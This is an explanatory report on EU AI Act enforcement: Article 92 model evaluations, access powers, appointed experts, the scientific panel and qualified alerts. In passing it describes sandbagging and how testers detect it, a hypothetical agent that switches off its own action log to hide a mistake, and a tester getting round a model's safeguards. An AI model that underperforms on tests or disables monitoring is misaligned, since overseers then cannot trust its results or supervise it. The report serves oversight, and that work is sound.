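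Before requesting access, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This would help the office find out which versions of a model exist and which it needs. The office could also ask how the provider reached its conclusions. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that access alone doesn't reveal decisions such as when to stop testing, and that providers have no duty to disclose them as decisions.

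If the Commission then requests access, it must state the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

### What access can the Commission demand?

Article 92 mentions source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send a model inputs and receive its outputs. Article 2 of the implementing regulation adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for all the access the provider's own employees have. Its decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline.

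The access the Commission demands has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights, for example, if it only wanted to check a copyright policy.

The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which may determine whether a test is feasible. Suppose testers want an agent to make ten attempts at each of 50 simulated networks, and each attempt takes six hours. The 500 attempts take 25 days if the provider allows five sessions at once, and two and a half days if it allows 50.

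Testers with "black-box" access see only the model's answers. They can find many dangerous abilities this way, but sampling answers can't efficiently cover the huge range of possible inputs, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The result therefore depends heavily on the tester's skill at drawing out what the model can do.

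Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 10,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It takes about 30,000 answers to raise that chance to 95 percent. A model with millions of users would give the same answer regularly.

Log-probabilities can help here. They show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, or short piece of text. A tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to find the probability of the whole:

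P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The tester doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the answer but must write it out in advance, and the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

Testers with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, and study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Both methods can help detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a model fails a set of chemistry questions but passes after brief training that contains no chemistry, it probably had the knowledge already.

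*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's warning that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

Testers may not need their own copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a provider can offer some of the deeper kinds of access through an API, without the weights leaving its servers. This is safer, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's controls. They wrote that, as of January 2026, external evaluators had not tried full "white-box" access, which includes activations, on any closed model. The Commission can therefore demand deeper access than outside testers were known to have had.

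With access to the hosting infrastructure, a tester could see which filters surround the model and whether the version under test is the one customers use. The ability to change the system's state is probably most useful for testing agents. A tester could pause an agent halfway through a task, remove a clue that it is being tested, and see whether its behavior changes.

Employee-level access matters because staff may use versions of a model that the public never sees. One example is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A tester with only the public version may not know whether the model cannot do a task or is refusing to do it.

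The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This removes much of the risk that the provider will read the office's private test questions in its logs. But Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails of evaluators' activity to protect against leaks and misuse. If the provider keeps no record, the Commission should keep its own, or nobody will be able to trace a leak. The Commission may also find it hard to verify that the logging is off.

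### Whom can the Commission appoint?

Article 4 of the implementing regulation gives the Commission three ways to choose its experts.

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It may use the call to set up a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can use one of the procedures in the EU's public procurement rules.

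The Commission could ask either a scientist who already advises the AI Office or a company that wins a tender to run the same model evaluation on its behalf.

The panel is the quickest source of experts. The AI safety tender, by contrast, took about six months from the call for bids to the start of work on Lot 5, which is far too long if a dangerous model is already on the market. But panel members serve as individuals, and a professor may not have a team of engineers or a secure place to run the tests. Testing organisations often have both. The regulation seems to allow the Commission to appoint them, because it requires the Commission to consider an expert's ownership, management and personnel. For a difficult case, the Commission could appoint an organisation to produce the evidence and a panel member to judge it.

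It is unclear whether the Commission could appoint an existing contractor without a new procedure. The contractors won a public tender, and its notice cites Article 92. But the tender predates Article 4 and was for technical assistance, so a losing bidder could argue that evaluating a model as an appointed expert is a different service. It would be safer for the contractor to answer a call and join the standing list.

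Whichever route the Commission uses, the experts must meet the same criteria as panel members: relevant expertise, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently and objectively.

### Security duties and the provider's objections

An appointed expert may see some of a company's most valuable secrets. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or can use, proper information security arrangements. The expert must maintain these arrangements throughout the appointment and protect business secrets. EU rules on professional secrecy still apply after the work ends.

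The regulation also requires experts, as the AI Act requires authorities, to protect the data they obtain and delete it when they no longer need it for the evaluation. An expert can therefore keep the general experience of testing a model, but may have to delete the transcripts that other researchers would need to check or reuse the work.

A provider can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert does not meet the criteria. The provider has no veto, and the regulation does not require the Commission to pause the evaluation while it considers the complaint. A veto or a mandatory pause would let a provider delay a test by objecting to one expert after another.

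The Commission may end an appointment for any of three reasons:

- a material change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence
- the expert fails to protect confidential information
- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The last of these is hard to meet. The clause also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to observations under Article 3(4), but the right to submit them is in Article 3(5). A court would probably read the reference as meaning Article 3(5).

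### A hypothetical evaluation

The following case is invented and uses the same 10 percent threshold for taking over a network as the earlier cyber example.

A provider releases a model and reports that the model took control of 3 of 50 simulated networks. The AI Office asks for details under Article 91 and learns that the provider ran the test with the model's safeguards on. It asks for results with the safeguards off, and the provider says it has none. The office now has grounds for an evaluation and consults the AI Board. In a structured dialogue with the provider, the office learns that the provider's engineers use a version of the model that doesn't refuse hacking requests.

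The Commission adopts a decision that requires access to this internal version and the public one. It asks for 30 working days of access through an API that can run 50 sessions at once, with no logging of the tests. The provider has ten working days to set this up. It may ask for an extension before the deadline, and the Commission then has to consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

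Meanwhile, the Commission checks the security arrangements of a cybersecurity researcher from the scientific panel and a testing company from its standing list, then appoints both. The provider objects that the researcher has never tested an AI agent. The Commission decides that the researcher's long experience of attacking networks is enough, particularly since the company knows agents well, and the work goes ahead.

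The experts use private tests from the AI Office's cyber contractor. With safeguards on, the model takes over 2 of the 50 networks. The internal version takes over 14, or 28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 42 percent. The underlying ability is clearly above the threshold, so the experts still have to determine how well the safeguards hold. One tester finds a way around them in three days.

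The experts then write a report, for which the implementing regulation sets no format or deadline. They could use the reporting template from the tender. The Commission decides what to do with the findings. Under Article 93, it could ask the provider to strengthen its safeguards. If it suspects an infringement and the danger is urgent, it may order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

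If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also ask to see the file. Some documents may be open only to the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not share the contents with the company.

It is unclear whether those outside experts could read the private test questions. They can normally see every document on the file, unredacted, except the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission could argue that its tests are internal.

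### Contractors, appointed experts and external evaluators

External evaluators, whom providers hire under the Code of Practice, do work that can look much like an Article 92 evaluation.

| | Contractor | Appointed expert | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | AI Office | Commission | Provider |
| Main task | Builds tests, risk models and tools | Evaluates a particular model | Tests the provider's own model |
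| Access to the model | No special right | Whatever the Commission requires under Article 92 | Whatever the provider grants |
| Results go to | AI Office | Commission | Provider, for its risk assessment |

The same organisation can have more than one role. METR, for example, has a contract with the AI Office and has also tested models for OpenAI.

External evaluators often get much less time and access than the Commission can demand for its experts. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with limited information is the minimum. They think companies could already offer the next level,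 which includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

The AI Office has started to work out who is qualified to be an external evaluator. It invited experts to an online workshop through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), and 19 organisations took part on 15 July 2026. The call explicitly excluded the requirements for panel members and for experts appointed by the Commission.

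There the office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes. An evaluator should know the subject, be skilled at testing for systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants responded positively but raised concerns, and the office may still change its views. If it later calls for Article 92 experts, it could reuse parts of this system in the selection criteria.

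A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a company over an extended period and have much the same access to its models, systems, staff and documents as employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 asks how long the evaluations should last, what evaluators should be able to publish, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

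More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on all leading AI companies to accept embedded evaluators. The signatories want the evaluators to have full editorial control and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

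Embedded evaluators could have nearly the same access as an appointed expert, and could start before a model is released. But unless the law changes, they will depend on the provider's consent. A provider that dislikes how an evaluation is going can decline to renew it, whereas it risks a fine if it refuses access under Article 92.

### What did the Future of Life Institute want changed?

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the implementing regulation in spring 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad access powers and the rule on logging. It also asked for changes on the length of evaluations, access to models without safeguards, and the publication of results. The final text includes none of these changes, but it does require experts to declare their interests, which the institute had also requested.

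Uuk recommended that the time allowed for an evaluation should match the model's complexity and risk, and that the Commission should be able to extend it. The final regulation sets no minimum evaluation time. The deadline it mentions is for the provider to open access, and the only extensions it mentions are those a provider requests. The Commission can probably still set a generous evaluation period as a condition in its decision. A minimum would have protected testers from pressure to finish quickly, but a fixed number of days could be too long for a simple check.

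Uuk also wanted the text to state that the Commission can test a model with and without its safeguards. The final version doesn't mention this, but the Commission has a good case that it can, because it may ask for everything employees can use, and the provider must remove constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation. A provider might reply that a helpful-only version is a different model, or that no such version exists. The first argument would be awkward for a company that has signed the Code. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code already requires signatories to give some external evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards. If no helpful-only version exists, the Commission may have to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

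The clearest omission concerns publication. Uuk proposed that the Commission publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, and let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings. The final text includes neither proposal. The Commission may still publish a summary if it protects confidential information, but the regulation gives outsiders no right to one. They may never learn that an evaluation took place or whether the experts did it well.

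### Has the Commission used these powers?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation, call for experts or standing list. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and most of its known enforcement work is still at that stage. On 6 December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

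The scientific panel discussed possible work on evaluations when it met on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention any member testing a model on the Commission's behalf.

The Commission could already have started an evaluation without telling the public, because it doesn't have to issue a call before appointing a panel member or announce the appointment afterward. But without a standing list, it can't quickly bring in a testing organisation from outside the panel. If it needs a model tested this winter, it will probably have to rely on panel members and its own staff, or try to use its existing contracts.

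## Who sits on the scientific panel, and what work can it be given?

The scientific panel's 60 members serve two-year terms, and most are academics. The AI Office can ask them to help develop tests, advise on which models pose systemic risk, and support national regulators. The panel can also take up a subject without being asked. By early December 2026 it had held two regular meetings and a special one, and was still working out the scope of its first projects.

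### From the AI Act to the first appointments

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up the panel and set its working rules in an implementing act, a more detailed regulation that needs the approval of member states. The article took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the same day as the duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, dated 7 March 2025, contains the rules. The Commission invited applications on 16 June, with a deadline of 14 September.

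The call was therefore still open when Article 68 took effect. The day before, the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) described the Act's main advisory bodies as "already launched", although the panel had rules and an application form but no members. Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), a note on a law firm's blog, called the panel's work "subject to delay".

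The European Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after applications closed and ten months after the rules for models took effect. It gave no reason for the timing when it announced the appointments, but the number of applications may partly explain it. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where the new member Judith Simon is a professor. The Commission had to assess applicants' expertise and interests while balancing nationality and gender.

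The delay did limited damage because the Commission could not compel providers to do anything until August 2026. But in those ten months it chose contractors for the AI safety tender and drafted the rules for Article 92 evaluations without a panel to consult on either.

### How did the Commission choose the members?

Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, which the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists:

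- evaluating what models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards, including ways to mark and detect AI-generated content
- risks from misuse and deployment, such as CBRN weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- cyber offence
- providers' own security, for example against theft of a model's weights
- risks that emerge from a model's own tendencies and abilities, such as deception or self-replication
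- measuring the computing power used in training.

They also needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific work on AI or its effects, and independence from AI providers. Expertise in one area was enough, which suits a panel that works in small teams. An expert on biological weapons who had never trained a model could qualify.

The Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The minimum applies only if a country has a suitable applicant and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must also make up at least four-fifths of the panel. On a panel of 60, at least 48 seats must go to EEA nationals, including 30 to meet the minimum of one per country, and at most 12 can go to people from elsewhere.

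Gender has less weight. The Commission must aim for gender balance as far as possible, and it prefers the underrepresented gender when choosing between equally qualified candidates.

Suitable candidates who were not appointed go on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. The Commission normally picks replacements from this list when it dismisses a member, and it can issue a new call if nobody on the list is suitable.

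Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the AI Act negotiations, criticized the quotas and wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include them. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone fully prepared for the work. He urged the Commission to use its exception to the quotas and look for people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that build them. He also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who would "actually do the work".

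The Commission filled a seat for every EU country anyway, but it still found some of the specialists Zenner had in mind, such as Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI. Even when every member is qualified, a quota can weaken the panel, because a fourth strong candidate from Germany may lose out to a weaker one from a country with no member yet. Only someone who had seen the rejected applications could judge how often this happened. Having members from every country may also be useful to the national regulators the panel helps, because they could work with someone who knows their country and language.

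### Does the panel meet the four-fifths rule?

The panel meets this requirement with one seat to spare. The totals below come from the 5 November 2026 version of the European Commission's published list of members, which gives one nationality for each.

| Nationality | Members | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|
| EU countries | 47 | 78.3% |
| Iceland and Norway | 2 | 3.3% |
| **Total that counts towards the four-fifths** | **49** | **81.7%** |
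| Switzerland | 1 | 1.7% |
| Other countries | 10 | 16.7% |

Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but the regulation counts only EFTA members that are in the EEA, and Switzerland is not. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the notice that opened the call, referred loosely to "EU or EFTA" countries, and Zenner also included Switzerland. This mistake does not affect whether the panel meets the requirement, because it needs 48 EEA nationals and has 49 without its Swiss member, Vincent Lenders.

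Seven countries each have the maximum of three members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, has none, probably because no suitable candidate applied. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt and Ukraine have one each.

In August the Commission named Alessandro Abate, one of the Italians, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. He was still on the list in November. If he gave up his seat and nobody replaced him, 48 of the remaining 59 members (81.4 percent) would be EEA nationals, which would still be enough.

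The rule classes members by nationality, which is a poor guide to where they work. Sahar Abdelnabi, who is Egyptian, and Maksym Andriushchenko, who is Ukrainian, count as outsiders although both work in Tübingen, Germany. The chair is Irish and counts as an insider, but works in Cambridge.

### Fields, employers and leaders

Most members work at universities, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Two research communities are well represented. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel. Their employers include the universities of Oxford, Amsterdam and Linköping, the CISPA research centre for information security in Germany, and NASK, a Polish national research institute. The University of Cambridge lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre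 for the Future of Intelligence on the panel. José Hernández-Orallo belongs to both groups, so together they account for 14 of the 60 members. People who already know each other's work can start quickly, but they may also overlook the same problems.

In its announcement, ELLIS describes each of its researchers as "representing" a country. This is misleading, since members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone.

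The panel's expertise extends beyond computer science. Judith Simon works on the ethics of information technology, Michèle Finck on law and Jakub Growiec on the economics of growth. Jassi Pannu and Cassidy Nelson specialise in biosecurity, and Lenders in cyber defence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known member.

The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them for the same two years, renewable once. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of AI. Moës is a Belgian economist who has led The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Both are better known for policy work than for testing models, which may suit posts that involve a lot of negotiation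 with the Commission.

### How does the panel divide up its work?

A panel of 60 is too large to write an opinion together, so the Commission can assign each task to a rapporteur, who is in charge of it, and two contributors. It chooses them in consultation with the chair, mainly for their expertise and availability, and checks for conflicts of interest and security concerns. The Commission must ask members before appointing them, and members can also volunteer. With three people to a task, the panel could in theory work on 20 tasks at once without assigning anyone to more than one.

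The secretariat, which the AI Office shares with the Joint Research Centre, manages conflicts of interest, handles requests from national authorities and checks that the panel follows its rules of procedure. It also proposes these rules, which need both its agreement and a simple majority of members, so Commission staff can block any change the members want.

The rules of procedure could make a large difference to how much the panel gets done. They have to cover voting, including the silence procedure, under which a text passes unless members object by a deadline. If an opinion needed 31 votes in favour, thirty members who didn't reply could block it, whereas under the silence procedure their lack of reply would let it through. The rules also set deadlines for members' tasks.

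The panel can gather evidence from outsiders through thematic hearings. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. Companies, academics and campaigners could give evidence, and the Commission must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

Panel members may start work on a qualified alert or another task on their own initiative at any time, so the AI Office can't keep the panel away from a subject by not asking about it.

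### Who gets paid, and how much?

Members are paid only for work as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office requested, not for tasks they start on their own initiative. They get no fee for attending meetings or commenting on other people's drafts, although the European Commission told applicants that it expected them to do both. The Commission reimburses travel and, where the secretariat thinks it appropriate, subsistence, as far as the budget allows.

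This arrangement is easier for a salaried professor than for an independent researcher who loses a day's income at every meeting. It also gives members a financial reason to prefer the AI Office's questions to their own, although the sums are unlikely to be large.

Neither the regulation nor the call gives a rate of pay for panel members. The regulation refers to the Commission's general provisions on paying experts, under which experts normally receive a fixed amount announced in advance, so members probably know what they will earn. A possible guide is the €450 a day that the Commission pays experts who evaluate proposals or monitor projects through its funding portal, but nothing shows that this rate applies to the panel. If it did, a task that took a rapporteur and two contributors ten days each would cost €13,500 in fees.

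### Advice on tests and on classifying models

Several of the panel's tasks under Article 68 concern general-purpose models. Besides sending qualified alerts, the panel can help develop methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks, as well as other tools and templates. It can also advise on how to classify models and the systems built on them, especially on whether a model poses systemic risk.

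The work on methods overlaps with the €9.08 million tender, which already pays contractors to build tests and reporting templates. A rapporteur with two contributors and a few weeks could not build a set of simulated hospital networks, but they could review one and assess whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the expert estimates behind a threshold are plausible. The AI Office badly needs such reviews of the tests it keeps private.

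The panel is already organising itself along lines similar to the five risk lots. At its meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission, members discussed possible work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation together with sociotechnical risks. These topics cover all five lots. The Commission has not announced any plan for members to check the contractors' work.

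Classification can be harder than the 10^25 threshold suggests. A common rule of thumb for the compute used to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. An invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Suppose its developer spends another 2 × 10^24 on later training and on generating practice problems with an older model. A recital in the Act counts both kinds of work, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. But the older model may have produced those problems for several projects, and someone has to decide how much of that compute belongs to this model.

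*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists the model's size, the size of its dataset and its number of registered users among the criteria for designating a model below the threshold. No formula combines them. If the provider challenged a designation in court, a panel opinion could help the Commission defend it, provided the opinion explained which evidence persuaded the experts and why.

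### How can national authorities get help?

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems that are already on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 69 Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States* reproduces the provision that lets member states call on the panel's experts for their own enforcement. The panel can also support cross-border investigations and help the AI Office when countries disagree about whether one of them was right to restrict an AI system.

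Suppose a company in Estonia sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on another company's general-purpose model. The national authority suspects that the tool marks down older people, but can't tell whether the cause is the tool's instructions or the model. A panel member could design a test that runs the same applications through both the tool and the model, changing only the applicant's age. If the model turned out to be the cause, the AI Office would want to know, because other products built on it may have the same fault.

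To get this help, the authority sends a request to the AI Office and explains why the panel's assistance is necessary and proportionate. The office considers how much capacity the panel has and whether other countries will still have effective access to it. It has two weeks to decide once the request is complete. If it asks for more information, the request does not count as complete until the authority replies. The office must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors.

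The two weeks cover only this screening. The regulation sets no deadline for the panel's answer, which could take months. Capacity may also become a problem. If each of the 27 member states made one successful request a year, the Commission would have to fill 81 places, more than one for every panel member, not counting the AI Office's own requests. Demand will probably stay well below that until December 2027, when the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment begin to apply.

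Member states may have to pay for the experts' help. The AI Act originally left the structure and level of the fees to an implementing act, but that act, adopted as a regulation in 2025, included no fee scale. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act to tie the fee to what the Commission itself pays the experts. A member state therefore won't face a higher rate than the Commission, but it can't look up the cost before asking for help because no rate has been published.

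### What has the panel published?

The secretariat must publish "without undue delay" the members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, any opinions and recommendations, and the conclusions of hearings. It can withhold an opinion to protect confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

By early December 2026, six months into the panel members' two-year term, the European Commission had published their names, biographies and declarations of interest. It does not appear to have published any rules of procedure, opinions or conclusions from hearings by then.

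The lack of opinions is understandable, since the members first met in person on 23 November and the AI Office was still telling them which of its priorities needed scientific input. The missing rules of procedure are harder to excuse, because they contain no trade secrets and without them outsiders cannot tell how the panel votes or how long it has to answer a question. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, adopted its rules on 16 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës attended the 16 November meeting to discuss how the two bodies could work together. They did the same two days later at the AI Board, which approved new rules of its own.

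Some of the panel's work may never appear as an opinion. Members contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission has summarised what it asked the companies but has not said which questions came from the panel.

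## What is a qualified alert, and what happens after one?

A qualified alert is a formal, reasoned warning about a general-purpose model that the scientific panel sends to the AI Office. The office has to decide within two weeks whether to act on the alert, but it is not required to act. As of early December 2026, no alert is publicly known.

A recital in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 is weaker and provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

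### When can the panel send one?

The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds. The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either:

- "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or
- meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, so the panel can issue an alert before anyone is harmed. But the first ground requires a specific model and a specific risk. Evidence that one widely used model switches off its own monitoring could justify an alert, while a general worry that AI agents are becoming harder to control would belong in an opinion.

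The second ground is useful for models that have not been classified. Suppose a provider trains a model with slightly less than 10^25 operations, and panel members find that it performs as well as models above the threshold. They can issue an alert without identifying a specific danger. If the Commission then designates the model, the provider's extra duties include reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

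An alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative. If an anonymous group released a powerful model for anyone to download, the panel would have no contact to name. Article 90 has no exception for this case, but the AI Office would probably accept an explanation instead.

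### From draft to decision

Regulation 2025/454, the European Commission's rules for the panel, sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without asking the AI Office. At least a simple majority of all members must then approve it, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which must also let the panel correct or withdraw it later.

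The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to make its decision. If the office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The regulation doesn't limit how many times the office can ask, and there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

The office then closes the alert or launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93. These measures range from a request for documents to an order to recall the model. The office can decide within two weeks whether to send the provider questions, but it would need much longer to establish whether a model is dangerous.

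Before acting, the office must inform the AI Board. The secretariat also consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. If the office closes the alert, the panel cannot appeal, but it can send a new alert with better evidence.

### How can the panel get information from a provider?

The panel can ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information under Article 91 and share the reply, but it can't demand anything from the provider directly. This procedure is separate from an alert, and the panel can also use it for other tasks, such as advising on how to classify a model.

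Only a task's rapporteur can make the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than the task requires. The AI Office then weighs the request against the provider's interest in keeping trade secrets.

| | Qualified alert | Information request |
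|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any members | The rapporteur for a task |
| Votes needed | 31 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks once complete | Two weeks once complete |
| If the AI Office says no | It closes the alert | It must give the panel its reasons |
| What the AI Board must hear | Any measure that the office takes | Regular reports on all requests and decisions |

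When the AI Office agrees to a request, it gives only the rapporteur and the two contributors access to the provider's reply, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and explain how the team will keep it secure. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

This protects providers, but the other 57 members may have to vote on whether to support a serious warning without seeing the strongest evidence for it. They would have to trust three colleagues, who must also be careful about how much they reveal in the draft.

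### A hypothetical alert, step by step

In a hypothetical case, three panel members test a popular AI agent through its public interface. In 6 of 200 tasks, the agent switches off the log that records its actions, apparently to hide a mistake. Banks and hospitals in several EU countries rely on the same kind of log to supervise the agent. The members think this is a concrete risk at Union level, but they want to know whether the provider has seen it happen to real customers.

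| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The three members start drafting an alert. |
| 15 February | At their request, the Commission appoints one of them as rapporteur and the other two as contributors. |
| 19 February | With authorisation from 22 members, the rapporteur asks for the provider's session records. |
| 26 February | The AI Office asks why the rapporteur needs all of the records. |
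| 1 March | The rapporteur limits the request to sessions in which logging stopped. The request is now complete, so the two weeks begin. |
| 12 March | The AI Office agrees, and the Commission gives the provider until 2 April to reply. |
| 6 April | The rapporteur and contributors get access to the reply. |
| 16 April | They send the finished draft to the whole panel. |
| 23 April | Voting closes with 33 members in favour and 11 against. |
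| 26 April | The panel sends the alert. |
| 29 April | The AI Office asks for transcripts of the members' own tests. |
| 3 May | The panel supplies them. The alert is now complete, so the two weeks begin. |
| 14 May | After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office decides to evaluate the model. |

The whole process takes 102 days, and the evaluation has still not started by the end of it. Most of that time is spent getting the provider's records. If the members had relied on their own tests, circulated a draft on 12 February and voted by 19 February, the office would have had to decide by 5 March, 32 days after the members began, unless it had further questions.

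Sending an alert without first requesting the provider's records is faster and would often be better. The panel needs only reason to suspect a risk, and the Commission can demand the records itself once it has the alert. Requesting them beforehand makes more sense when the public evidence is too thin to persuade 31 members.

### Can members request data for an alert they started themselves?

Members can request the provider's information if the Commission appoints one of them as rapporteur, as it does in the example. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each task, but it doesn't have to. Without a rapporteur, members can go on writing their alert but have no way to request that information.

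The Commission clearly has the power to appoint a rapporteur for an alert. Article 68 of the AI Act lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks, and the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for any of them. The recital on alerts also presents information requests as a way to equip the panel to issue alerts. The Commission would find it hard to argue that alerts are a special case.

Members also could not easily avoid the problem by going to someone who is already a rapporteur on a related subject. A rapporteur who obtained records to help design a cyber test, for example, has promised to use them only for that purpose. Reusing them in an alert would probably break the promise, unless the original request had mentioned that use.

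Naming a rapporteur lets the office know who had access to confidential records if they leak, and lets the secretariat check for conflicts of interest before anyone sees a company's secrets. But the Commission controls the appointment, even when members want to warn about something it has overlooked or would rather not pursue. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this problem by committing the secretariat to answer a request for a rapporteur within a few days, though the Commission would have to cooperate.

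In the meantime, members can gather evidence without a rapporteur by testing public versions of a model, reading other people's research and talking to the model's users. They can also ask for a hearing, which the regulation explicitly allows for alerts, but its conclusions are published, so it is poorly suited to discussing confidential information.

### Does unpaid work discourage alerts?

The pay rules probably discourage members from starting alerts, at least a little. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office requested, so members who start an alert themselves aren't paid for it, even if the Commission later appoints one of them as rapporteur. If the office acts on the alert, it will presumably pay the members who advise on what to do next, but they may not be the ones who wrote it.

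Lack of time is probably a bigger obstacle than lack of money. Most members have university salaries, and many accepted a seat because they worry about these risks. But a good alert might take three people two weeks each, and a member who also has paid work to do for the AI Office has an obvious reason to do that first. Members would be more likely to neglect less dramatic risks, such as a model that slowly makes hiring less fair, than emergencies that everyone is already talking about.

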